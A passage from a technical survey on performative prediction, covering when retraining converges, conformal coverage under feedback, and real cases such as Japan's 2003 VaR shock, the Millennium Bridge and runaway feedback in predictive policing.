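\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert .
$$

If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, the factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

The proof tracks how the distance between two models changes over one round of retraining. If the models are a distance $r$ apart, their data are at most $\varepsilon r$ apart in Wasserstein distance. At the best model for the first data set, the average slope of the loss is zero. On the second data set, the average slope at the same point is at most $\beta\varepsilon r$, because the slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit that a case moves. The slope also rises by at least $\gamma$ for each unit that the model moves, so the best model for the second data set lies within $\beta\varepsilon r/\gamma$ of the best model for the first. Retraining leaves the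 stable model unchanged, so if one of the two models is the stable one and $\beta\varepsilon < \gamma$, the other gets closer to it every round.

For the coin, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the factor is $\varepsilon=0.2$, and the distance to the stable point falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.002. With a factor of 0.9, reducing the distance tenfold would take 22 rounds.

The theorem assumes that the bank sees the whole distribution in each round. With a finite number of cases, Perdomo and colleagues halve the limit on sensitivity to $\varepsilon<\gamma/(2\beta)$, and the number of cases that guarantees convergence grows exponentially with the number of features in each case.

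### What fails without the assumptions

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. Without strong convexity, this can happen however small $\varepsilon$ is. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the deployed parameter $\theta$ produces the outcome $\varepsilon\theta$, the loss is $\beta$ times the outcome times the new parameter, and parameters lie between $-1$ and 1. If $\theta$ is positive, the outcome is positive and the loss is lowest at $-1$. Deploying $-1$ makes the outcome negative, so the loss is then lowest at 1. Retraining therefore alternates between $-1$ and 1 forever, although $\theta=0$ is stable. Perdomo and colleagues also give examples where retraining fails because the loss isn't jointly smooth or because the sensitivity is $\gamma/\beta$ or more.

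Abrupt reactions are worse because there may be no stable model. Suppose a model predicts $\theta$, the outcome is 1 if $\theta$ is below one half and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 causes the outcome 1, so retraining moves the prediction to 1. That causes the outcome 0, so retraining moves it back to 0. Each deployed model has a loss of 1, the worst possible, while a prediction of one half would have a loss of one quarter.

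When feedback is smooth but strong, a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence, as Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video would hold viewers for 1 minute on its merits, and each predicted minute adds $b=1.5$ more. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on without limit. If the training objective includes a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared prediction, the rule becomes

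$$
f_{t+1}=\frac{s+b f_t}{1+\lambda},
$$

where $s$ is the 1 minute of stable signal, the part that does not depend on the model. Except when it starts at the fixed point, retraining converges if and only if $|b|<1+\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the predictions run 0.5, 0.88, 1.16 and approach 2 minutes.

Viewers then watch for 4 minutes, twice the prediction. Because of the penalty, retraining converges on a model whose predictions are always too low, so a guarantee of its accuracy would need a correction. If $b$ is the same for all videos, the predictions still rank them in the right order. If $b$ varies, a video with a signal of 1.2 minutes and $b=1$ gets a prediction of 1.2 minutes, below the 2 minutes predicted for the video in the example, which has a weaker signal.

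Hardt also shows how to measure the strength of feedback from two retraining steps, long before retraining settles. The coin's parameter rose by 0.04 and then by 0.008, and the ratio of these steps is $\varepsilon=0.2$. By Hardt's analysis, the ratio isolates the feedback only if nothing else changes between the steps. He extends the same approach to language models that developers retrain partly on the models' own output.

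### What stability leaves open

A bound on the loss measured under a stable model, like one for a stable policy, still holds as long as the distribution map stays the same. A conformal threshold that recalibration leaves unchanged keeps its coverage for the same reason. However, the guarantee covers only the loss, which may be a poor measure of harm.

In the coin example, the risky type's default rate rises from 70% before deployment to 75% under the stable model, while the other type's falls from 30% to 25%. If four fifths of applicants are of the risky type, the overall default rate rises from 62% to 65%, and the performatively optimal model raises it to 66%. The bank's forecasts are more accurate partly because it has made more people default. The default rate would exceed a 62% limit set from the old records, even though the loss stayed within its limit.

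The reverse happens at $\varepsilon=-0.2$, for instance if the bank gives debt advice to the applicants it flags. At $\theta=0.20$ the loss rises above its predicted value, but the overall default rate falls to about 60%. An analyst who monitored only forecast accuracy would raise an alarm about the helpful effect and miss the harmful one.

Stability doesn't guarantee a low loss either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that all stable and optimal models lie within $2c\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $c$ is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. With parameters between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.4 for the first coin, whose stable and optimal points are actually 0.08 apart. Even when all the conditions of the theorem hold, the bound can allow retraining to converge to the worst model available. Take a coin with no bias of its own, $\varepsilon=0.8$ and $\theta$ between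 $-0.5$ and 0.5. Its performative risk is $0.25-0.6\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta=0$. A model with $\theta=0.5$ forecasts heads with certainty for one type, is right 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.10. Retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.4, then to 0.32 and on towards 0, and the loss rises to 0.154, then to 0.189 and on towards 0.25.

### People who remember earlier models

The distribution map has no memory, so it leaves out the gradual adjustment that Rank and colleagues model for policies. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the map with a transition rule,

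$$
d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t),
$$

in which the new distribution $d_t$ depends on the previous one as well as on the current model. They look for a stable pair: a distribution that stays put while the model is in use, and a model that is the best one for that distribution.

The sensitivity limit covers both the old distribution and the model, so the new distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of their changes. Retraining then converges if $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma)<1$, which is stricter than $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma<1$. When $\beta=\gamma$, the stricter condition requires $\varepsilon<1/2$ instead of $\varepsilon<1$.

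An example based on theirs shows why. Suppose the model predicts a single number $\theta$, and the next outcome is $1+0.6\theta$. Retraining gives 1, 1.6, 1.96, and approaches 2.5. If 0.6 of the previous outcome also carries over, so that $d_t=1+0.6\,d_{t-1}+0.6\,\theta_t$, retraining gives 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keeps growing. With one model left in place, the carried-over part would accumulate until each unit of $\theta$ had moved the outcome by $0.6/(1-0.6)=1.5$ units. In general the long-run sensitivity is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the stricter condition amounts to putting this value into the original theorem. An analyst who estimated sensitivity from the first round after each deployment would get 0.6 instead of 1.5 and wrongly expect retraining to converge.

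Delayed responses cause less trouble than responses that accumulate. Brown and colleagues also study a population of $k$ groups, in which the first responds to the current model, the second to the one before, and so on. Here the original condition is enough for retraining to converge. They simulated this case using credit records of 18,357 people, copied into three groups, and compared retraining every round with waiting three rounds for every group to catch up. Waiting took fewer retraining rounds when responses were weak or moderate, but more time overall. Over the first ten rounds, with retraining every round, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest. The researchers wrote the rule by which applicants respond, so the simulation tests the retraining methods but not the assumption about how people respond.

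They acknowledge that an institution can choose its loss function but has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition rule exists, or to measure how sensitive it is. They therefore advise reading their guarantees as conditional on the world not reacting too strongly.

### Random mixtures of models

The conditions on sensitivity exclude many real systems. For example, Wisconsin public schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and pupils just below it are much more likely to graduate than those just above. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite this jump as evidence against a smooth distribution map. They also cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is well above 1. This means it is at least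 as hard as problems such as finding equilibria in games, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

A developer can pick a model at random from a fixed mixture for each deployment. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. The developer can find a stable mixture with a no-regret algorithm. The regret of a sequence of models is its total loss minus that of the best single model, chosen with hindsight for the same data. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round tends to zero whatever data arrive, even data that react to each model. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes has this property when the loss is convex.

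Farina and Perdomo need no condition on the distribution map because the no-regret guarantee holds even when the data depend on the deployed models. Suppose the developer deploys $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ and draws one case from the distribution that each model induces. The average loss on these cases is then at most the average loss of any single model on the same cases, plus the average regret. The sampling errors average out, so the equal mixture of all $T$ models is stable up to the average regret.

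In the threshold example, retraining on only the latest data made the model's prediction jump between 0 and 1. With retraining on all past data, the prediction starts at 1 and goes to 0, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, approaching one half. The average loss approaches a quarter, the lowest possible. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports a related result, that retraining on a combination of earlier distributions can speed up convergence without further assumptions.

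The argument also covers several developers whose models shape the same data, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier theorem required the squares of the developers' $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ values to sum to less than 1. Thirty developers with a value of 0.2 each would break this condition. The new result requires only that each developer run its own no-regret algorithm.

For a general convex loss, the average regret after $T$ deployments shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so an error of 0.001 takes on the order of a million deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces this to roughly $d\log(1/\eta)$ deployments for a model with $d$ parameters and a target error $\eta$. With ten parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 70, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

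In each round the new method deploys a model, estimates the slope of its loss from the resulting cases and uses this slope to discard part of the remaining parameter space. When little space is left, it calculates how much weight each deployed model should get in the mixture, without any further deployments. In the worst case, no method can reach a small error with substantially fewer deployments. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is itself stable, so the developer doesn't have to randomise.

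Farina and Perdomo suppose that a large social media platform can release a new model only a few dozen times a year, and seventy deployments is still a lot for such an organisation. The result also requires a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is usually not convex in its parameters. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least a quarter.

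Farina and Perdomo extend the first result to data that depend on the whole history of deployments, again without conditions. The guarantee is then that no single model would have had a lower average loss than the deployed sequence of models on the data that sequence produced. Deploying another model from the start might have led to different data and much less harm, but the theorem doesn't compare the two histories.

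A guarantee for a mixture also applies only to the average over its models. In the threshold example, suppose outcome 1 is an injury. The model at one half never causes an injury and the models just below one half always do, so the stable mixture causes one about half the time. Its average loss is the lowest possible, but that average does not bound the risk of any one model in it.

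## How much feedback a statistical guarantee can absorb

The results on retraining bound a model's average loss. Safety claims more often bound the probability of an event, such as a pedestrian being outside the circle around their predicted position. In their preprint *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) describe the strength of the feedback by one number, $L$. They prove that the conformal guarantee they want is impossible in the worst case once $L$ reaches 1, and that below 1 it takes more data the closer $L$ gets to 1.

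### Sensitivity in total variation

A distribution map $D$ is $L$-sensitive if, for every pair of predictors $f$ and $g$,

$$
\mathrm{TV}(D(f),D(g))\le L\,d(f,g),
$$

where $d$ is a distance between predictors that the analyst chooses. Mahrous and Di Pietro use total variation instead of the Wasserstein distance of the retraining theorems because coverage is the probability of an event.

Their lending example shows where $L$ comes from. A bank lends to applicants whose credit score, a number between 0 and 1, is at least $\theta$. An applicant with score $x$ defaults with probability $g_0(x)$ without the loan and $g_0(x)+\lambda$ with it. The scores themselves stay the same, so moving the threshold affects only applicants whose scores lie between the old and the new value. If the density of applicants is at most $B$, meaning that a band of scores of width $w$ never contains more than a share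 $Bw$ of them, then

$$
\mathrm{TV}(D(\theta),D(\theta'))\le\lambda B\,|\theta-\theta'| ,
$$

and $L=\lambda B$.

Suppose the loan raises the probability of default by 20 percentage points and 3% of applicants fall in each band of width 0.01 near the threshold. Then $\lambda=0.2$, $B=3$ and $L=0.6$. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the decision for 15% of applicants and makes each of them 20 points less likely to default, so the distribution of the data shifts by 0.03 in total variation distance. Prediction sets that covered 90% of outcomes before the change still cover at least 87%. This drop in coverage can fall entirely on the 15% who no longer get a loan, and coverage among them may drop from 90% to 70%. If 8% of applicants fell in each band, $L$ would be 1.6.

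### Coverage at equilibrium

Coverage measured today may not survive the next round of retraining, so Mahrous and Di Pietro ask for coverage at the point where retraining settles. If $f^\star$ is a performatively stable predictor, prediction sets $C$ have equilibrium coverage when

$$
P_{(X,Y)\sim D(f^\star)}\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha .
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of a miss, because $\delta$ has another use below.

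A developer rarely has $f^\star$ itself. Suppose she has a predictor $\hat f$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. She deploys $\hat f$, collects new calibration cases and computes the conformal threshold from them. The cases come from $D(\hat f)$, so the sets cover at least $1-\alpha$ of further outcomes from $D(\hat f)$, on average over calibration samples. Now hold the calibration sample fixed and let $A$ be the event that a new outcome falls inside its prediction set. The total variation inequality gives

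$$
P_{D(f^\star)}(A)\ \ge\ P_{D(\hat f)}(A)-\mathrm{TV}(D(\hat f),D(f^\star))\ \ge\ P_{D(\hat f)}(A)-L\varepsilon .
$$

Averaging over calibration samples shows that coverage at equilibrium is at least $1-\alpha-L\varepsilon$. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this the coverage transfer theorem. With $L=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a 90% coverage guarantee falls to 82%.

The developer has to collect the calibration cases after she has fixed $\hat f$, or the scores would not be exchangeable.

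She also needs to estimate $\varepsilon$ without knowing $f^\star$. If each round of retraining multiplies the distance to $f^\star$ by at most $r$, the remaining distance is at most $r/(1-r)$ times the size of the last step. The bank's coin had $r=0.2$, and its parameter moved from 0.24 to 0.248 in one round, so at most 0.002 remained. For this coin $L$ is also 0.2, since raising the forecast by one point raises the default rate by 0.2 points. The loss of coverage is therefore at most 0.04 percentage points.

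The penalty $L\varepsilon$ does not shrink with the acceptable miss rate. If $L=0.8$ and the developer wants to keep a 0.1% miss rate from reaching 0.2%, her predictor must be within 0.00125 of the stable one.

### Two coins that no sample can tell apart

The impossibility result for $L\ge1$ uses two hypothetical coins. A predictor is a forecast $\theta$ of the probability of heads, and the loss is the squared error, so the best forecast is the actual probability. For some small $\eta$, the rising coin lands heads slightly more often than forecast, with probability $\min(\theta+\eta,\,1-\eta)$, and the falling coin slightly less often, with probability $\max(\theta-\eta,\,\eta)$. Changing the forecast by one percentage point changes either coin's probability of heads by at most one point, so $L=1$.

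Suppose $\eta$ is 0.001 and the forecast starts at 50%. The rising coin then lands heads 50.1% of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 50.1%. That makes the coin land heads 50.2% of the time, and after about 500 rounds the forecast settles at 99.9%. With the falling coin, it settles at 0.1%. At equilibrium, with a 90% target, the only valid prediction set that leaves out an outcome is "heads" for the rising coin and "tails" for the falling one, so a developer who wants such a set must know which coin she has.

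With enough flips, she can find out which coin she has. If she deploys a forecast of 0.2%, the rising coin should give about 30 heads in 10,000 flips and the falling coin about 10. But if $\eta$ is 0.00001, the corresponding forecast is 0.002%, and the expected number of heads in 10,000 flips is 0.3 for the rising coin and 0.1 for the falling one, so she will usually see none. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that the information in $n$ flips is at most proportional to $n\eta$, whatever forecasts she deploys and in whatever order. So for every sample size there is a pair of coins that she cannot reliably tell apart.

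From this they conclude that, for $L\ge1$, no procedure with a fixed number of cases can guarantee both equilibrium coverage and informative sets in every $L$-sensitive environment that has a stable predictor. The sets must be informative because a procedure that always returns "heads or tails" has perfect coverage but is useless. The coverage guarantee also has to hold for each set the procedure returns, not just on average over calibration samples as in ordinary conformal prediction. With only an average guarantee, the developer could return both outcomes nine times in ten and guess the rest of the time. Her average coverage would be at least 90%, even though the guesses would be worthless.

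### The cost of feedback below 1

When $L$ is below 1, small differences between environments still grow at equilibrium, but only by a limited factor. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $a+L\theta$. Like the bank's coin, it has a stable forecast, here $a/(1-L)$. If another coin's probability is higher by $\delta$ at every forecast, its stable forecast is higher by

$$
\frac{\delta}{1-L}.
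$$

With $L=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, suppose one coin has $a=0.085$ and the other has $a=0.095$. At a forecast of 50%, they land heads 53.5% and 54.5% of the time. At equilibrium, the rates are 85% and 95%. The second coin's extra point raises its forecast, which raises its rate by another 0.9 points, then 0.81 points and so on, until the gap between the coins is ten points.

With a 90% target, "heads" is a valid set for the 95% coin but not for the 85% coin. The coins differ by one percentage point at every forecast, so the developer can't make them easier to tell apart by choosing her forecasts, and she needs on the order of 10,000 flips. Without feedback, she would see the ten-point difference directly and need at most about a hundredth as many.

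Detecting a difference $\delta$ takes a number of cases proportional to $1/\delta^2$. To keep the error at equilibrium below $\Delta$, the developer has to detect differences of $(1-L)\Delta$, so the number of cases grows like

$$
\frac{1}{(1-L)^2\Delta^2}.
$$

Mahrous and Di Pietro call the factor $1/(1-L)^2$ the "price of performativity". It is 4 at $L=0.5$, about 11 at $L=0.7$ and 100 at $L=0.9$. The dependence on $\Delta$ matters just as much for rare harms, because keeping the excess miss rate below 0.1 percentage points takes 400 times as many cases as keeping it below 2 points.

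Their formal statement covers procedures that must return informative sets at least some fixed share of the time, whichever coin they face. This condition doesn't fit the argument well, because "heads" falls five points short of the target for the 85% coin even if the developer knows which coin she has, so the shortfall isn't due to a lack of data. The argument works better for a developer who leaves out an outcome only when she can do so validly. She should return "heads" for the 95% coin and both outcomes for the 85% coin, but with too few flips she will treat the two coins alike.

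Mahrous and Di Pietro also give two procedures that reach equilibrium coverage. Both retrain for several rounds on new data, then deploy the resulting predictor and calibrate it on more new cases. One chooses from a finite list of predictors. The number of cases it needs grows like $1/(1-L)^3$ because it has to divide them among more rounds as $L$ approaches 1. The other discards the early rounds and averages the later predictors, which cancels much of the sampling error. The number of cases it needs grows like $1/(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho=L\beta/\gamma$ and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the smoothness and convexity constants from the retraining theorem. When $\beta=\gamma$, this matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. When $\beta/\gamma=1.25$ and $L=0.8$, $\rho$ is 1 and the guarantee no longer holds, even though $L$ is below 1.

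### Simulations and a credit-scoring study

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested the predicted cost on a simulated outcome with a bell-shaped distribution, a spread of 1 and a mean of $0.3+L\theta$. They ran the averaging procedure 2,000 times for each combination of $L$, from 0 to 0.7, and sample size, from 50 to 100,000. For each $L$ they recorded the smallest sample $n^\star$ at which the miss rate was within two percentage points of the 10% target. The fitted law was

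$$
n^\star\approx\frac{107}{(1-L)^2}+97 .
$$

| $L$ | Theoretical cost factor | Cases needed by the fitted law | Ratio to $L=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 204 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 525 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 1,286 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 (extrapolated) | 100 | 10,797 | 53 |

The measured increase is smaller than the theoretical factor because the 97 cases in the last term don't depend on feedback. The fit is also rough, since the simulation used only nine sample sizes, each at least twice the one before.

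One test of the transfer theorem measured the coverage of predictors deployed at various distances $\varepsilon$ from the stable one, for five values of $L$. For $L\varepsilon$ up to 0.3, predictors with the same product $L\varepsilon$ had coverage within three percentage points of each other, and coverage always stayed above $1-\alpha-L\varepsilon$. This was an easy test, because moving the mean of the test distribution by 0.1 changes it by only about 0.04 in total variation distance.

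They also ran their procedure on pairs of coins with $L$ between 0.7 and 1.2, using 300,000 cases for each value. As $L$ approached 1 from below, coverage stayed near 90% only because the procedure returned both outcomes more and more often. In another simulation, they used the rising and falling coins with $\eta=0.5/n$. The procedure failed in every run at $n=100$ and at all tested sizes of 5,000 or more, and in about 74% of runs at $n=500$. At the larger sizes it almost always returned both outcomes. These runs test only this procedure, so the result for other procedures depends on the proof.

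The credit-scoring study uses real records from a public competition, but the applicants change their features by a rule that the researchers wrote. When a developer calibrates on records from before any manipulation, coverage falls well below the 90% target as manipulation gets stronger, while the prediction intervals stay about as wide as before. A second developer, who retrains repeatedly and calibrates on fresh data, keeps coverage close to 90% but with much wider intervals. Mahrous and Di Pietro compare only these two, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from fresh calibration alone.

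### What the threshold does and does not rule out

Fresh calibration works at any $L$ if the developer keeps $\hat f$ deployed after calibrating on cases from $D(\hat f)$, because the penalty in the transfer theorem is then zero. In the two-coin example, with $\eta=0.001$ and a forecast that stays at 95%, the rising coin lands heads 95.1% of the time and the falling coin 94.9%. The set "heads" is valid for both, so the developer doesn't need to know which coin she has unless she keeps retraining. In that case, the forecast would take more than 900 rounds to reach the falling coin's equilibrium.

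The impossibility result also concerns the worst environment with sensitivity at most $L$, so it doesn't settle what happens in a particular one. For example, a coin could land heads 55% of the time for forecasts up to 30%, with the rate rising steadily to 95% at a forecast of 50% and staying there. Between those two forecasts, the rate rises two points for each point of forecast, so $L=2$. Yet retraining from a forecast of 0 moves the forecast to 55% and then to 95%, where it stays, and "heads" is a valid set. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating $L$ from pilot deployments and, if it is 1 or more, limiting how strongly predictions affect decisions, but this coin wouldn't need such a limit. They acknowledge that a single $L$ summarises the feedback everywhere and that more local measures would be a natural next step.

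Forecasts can also be calibrated however strong the feedback is. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as forecast, so that those given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because they can defeat themselves. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a developer can always find calibrated forecasts, if necessary by randomising them, when predictions affect outcomes but not the features of each case. This holds however abruptly outcomes react to forecasts, and the error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of cases, as it does without feedback. The result is compatible with the impossibility result because a forecast of 50% is accurate to within $\eta$ for both the rising and the falling coin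 but rules out neither heads nor tails.

Fresh calibration has a weakness if people respond to the threshold it produces. Suppose a bank asks each borrower for a deposit equal to the top of the predicted range of losses. Recalibrating changes the deposits and therefore who applies, so the recalibrated system is a new deployment. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) addresses this by having the developer list a family of possible responses, which can include responses to every threshold she might choose. For each calibration case, she computes the prediction error under every response and keeps the largest, then sets the threshold from these worst errors. The prediction sets then cover the outcome with the chosen probability for all the listed responses at once.

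If the real response is not in the family, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between it and the closest response in the family. This limit is useless when responses are deterministic. If a borrower overstates her income by £1,001 and the family contains only an overstatement of £1,000, the distance is 1, the maximum possible. Csillag and colleagues therefore advise adding randomness to the family. They assume that people can change the features that the predictor sees but not the outcome. In *Performative Risk Control* (2025), the developer instead adjusts the threshold gradually while keeping a chosen measure of risk under control throughout.

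Whether $L$ is above or below 1 depends on how the analyst measures distance between predictors. If the bank's credit scores ran from 0 to 1,000 instead of from 0 to 1, the same applicants and loans would give $L=0.0006$ instead of 0.6. The transfer theorem is unaffected, because $\varepsilon$ becomes a thousand times larger and $L\varepsilon$ stays the same. In the coin examples, the threshold of 1 has a natural meaning because forecasts are probabilities and the loss is the squared error, so $L$ is also the factor by which retraining can multiply an error.

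Outside such cases, $L$ and the retraining factor can differ. If the mean in the bell-shaped simulation were $0.3+1.2\,\theta$, each round of retraining would multiply the distance from the stable point by 1.2, and the predictor would diverge. But the total variation distance would grow by at most about 0.48 per unit of $\theta$, so $L$ as the preprint defines it would be only about 0.48. The retraining theorem that Mahrous and Di Pietro rely on measures sensitivity in Wasserstein distance. Total variation bounds that distance only if the data lie in a bounded range.

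*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) uses different distances again. It compares predictors by their predictions, since people react to those and not to a network's internal parameters, and it compares distributions by the χ² divergence, an average of squared relative changes in probability. In one of the paper's credit simulations, the bank rejects each application with a probability between 90% and 100%, depending on the predicted risk, and rejected applicants resubmit with new values for the features that are easy to change. The sensitivity measured with these distances is about 1.1, and the paper's theorem still shows that retraining converges. If Wasserstein distance replaces the χ² divergence and the other assumptions stay the same, retraining can alternate between two models forever, however small the sensitivity.

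## Feedback measured in deployed systems

The guarantees described so far depend on how strongly people react to a deployed system, which researchers have rarely measured. Much of the evidence comes from economists' reconstructions of market crises and from simulations that combine real records with an assumed reaction. Experiments on real users are scarcer. The financial cases come first because in them the risk bound itself set off the reaction.

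### Risk limits that move the market

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. Banks estimate it from past price changes. If daily changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the 1% VaR is $2.33\,\sigma$ times the value of the portfolio. A bank with £100 million of bonds and a $\sigma$ of 0.5% has a VaR of about £1.2 million. VaR is a fixed-model risk bound because it assumes tomorrow's price change comes from the same distribution as past ones.

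Banks also set limits on VaR. Suppose the limit is £1.5 million and $\sigma$ rises to 0.8%. The bank's VaR is now about £1.9 million, although the bank has bought nothing, and it has to sell about £20 million of bonds to get back under the limit. If many banks hold similar bonds and use similar calculations, they all sell at once. The price falls further, the measured $\sigma$ rises again, and the banks have to sell more after the next calculation.

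Japanese traders called a 2003 sell-off of government bonds the "VaR shock". Hattori (服部, 2023) reconstructs it from market data in *VaRショックについて* ("On the VaR Shock"). The yield on ten-year bonds rose from about 0.4% in June to 1.6% in September. A rise of one percentage point lowers the price of such a bond by roughly 10%. The large city banks cut their holdings in June, August and September, as the VaR explanation predicts, while regional banks hardly changed theirs.

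Hattori nevertheless doubts that VaR limits were the whole cause. Share prices rose during the same months, and the banks' gains on shares offset some of their losses on bonds, so the VaR of their whole portfolios may have fallen even though the VaR of their bonds probably rose. Other explanations include rules that force a sale after a fixed loss, fading hopes that the central bank would keep buying bonds, and rising yields abroad. The first rise in Japanese yields, in June and July, closely followed American yields. The second, in late August and September, followed them less closely, and researchers at the Bank of Japan attributed it to domestic causes, including banks' efforts to hedge. Nobody has established how much of the episode the risk limits caused.

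### Endogenous risk and the Millennium Bridge

Endogenous risk is economists' term for risk that a system generates or amplifies internally. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) compares financial markets to the Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge that swayed so violently on its opening day in June 2000 that some pedestrians clung to the rails. The bridge then stayed closed for more than 18 months.

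A walker on a bridge pushes sideways with about 25 newtons of force, alternating left and right in a cycle of about one second. If a thousand people walk independently, these pushes largely cancel. But when the bridge moves, everyone adjusts their stance at the same moment, which pushes the bridge further and makes everyone adjust again. Danielsson and Shin argue that once a gust of wind has started the movement, the probability of a thousand people walking in step is close to one, although an engineer who assumed independent steps would put it close to zero.

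In the engineers' later tests, each additional walker increased the movement only slightly up to 156 people, but ten more made it grow sharply. A trial with 100 people would have given almost no warning. A pilot deployment of any system whose users react to each other's reactions could miss a problem in the same way.

Danielsson and Shin expect endogenous risk wherever people react to their surroundings and their actions change those surroundings. They compare standard risk models to roulette, where the bets don't affect the wheel, and markets in a crisis to poker. The roulette model does little harm when traders hold varied positions, but it fails when many of them follow the same strategy, which is when risk managers need their models most.

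The first historical case is the American stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds then used portfolio insurance, a rule that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. Formal programmes covered about $100 billion, around 3% of the market's value, and informal versions probably added a lot more. Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October the market fell about 10%. Under their rules, the funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares by then, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so much of the selling was still to come when the market opened on Monday. That day much of the market for individual shares stopped functioning. The funds had calculated their protection assuming they could always sell near the current price, which was true only while few others were selling.

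In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and its many imitators held similar positions with borrowed money. When prices moved against them, lenders demanded more collateral, the funds sold assets to raise it, and the sales moved prices further against them.

The clearest comparison comes from the currency market in October of that year. Many investors had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, and to close these positions they had to buy yen back. On 7 and 8 October the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112, then recovered to 119 by the end of trading in New York. Over that week it lost about 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark. Bad news about the American economy should have hurt the dollar against both currencies, so the difference suggests that the rush to repay yen loans caused most of the fall. This is an inference, since nobody can rerun the week without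 the loans.

### A market model in which every estimate is right

In Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, the authors isolate the effect of VaR limits in a mathematical model. Financial firms in the model care only about expected profit, but each must keep its VaR no higher than its capital. Firms trade according to the volatility they expect, their trades help determine the actual volatility, and in equilibrium the two are equal. If $V$ is the total capital of the firms, the volatility is

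$$
\sigma(V)=\sigma_0\,w\,e^{-w}\,\mathrm{Ei}(w),\qquad w=\frac{c}{V}.
$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the volatility that outside news would cause without such firms, $c$ depends on the size of the other investors and the strictness of the limit, and $\mathrm{Ei}$ is the exponential integral.

The researchers' illustrative values are 40% a year for $\sigma_0$ and 12.5 for $c$. If the firms have capital of 12.5, volatility is about 28%, because they have room under their limits to absorb shocks. If losses reduce their capital to about 4, they have to sell when prices fall, and volatility rises to about 59%. If they have no capital, they leave the market and volatility returns to 40%.

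In this model, the firms' volatility estimates are always correct, so an inspector who compared them with actual price changes would find no error, even when the limits have helped raise volatility by almost half. Similarly, in the bank example, a performatively stable model forecasts default accurately after raising the default rate.

The equation is a theoretical result, and the firms' reactions follow from its assumptions. In separate market simulations, Danielsson, Zigrand and Shin also found that risk regulation lowered prices and liquidity and raised volatility, especially in a crisis.

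Regulators have sometimes relaxed their limits for this reason. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. In April 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, the European Central Bank's supervisors temporarily reduced the capital that banks had to hold against market risk.

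### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software affects its own data by directing where officers look. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this feedback in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. The programs they examined, then in use in several American cities, sent patrols to areas with many recorded incidents. Officers recorded the crimes they found there, and those records informed the next day's patrols.

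The model has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls represents the program's current estimate of A's share of crime.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The long-run share of patrols in A is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The program never detects that the areas are alike, because it gets no information about an area while the officer is elsewhere. If the officer instead finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, then in the long run B gets all the patrols with probability 1, although it has only 52% of the crime.

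Real departments also record crimes that residents report, wherever the officers are. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the long-run share of patrols when reports make up part of the data. For the same two areas, it gives these values:

| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48%, its share of crime |

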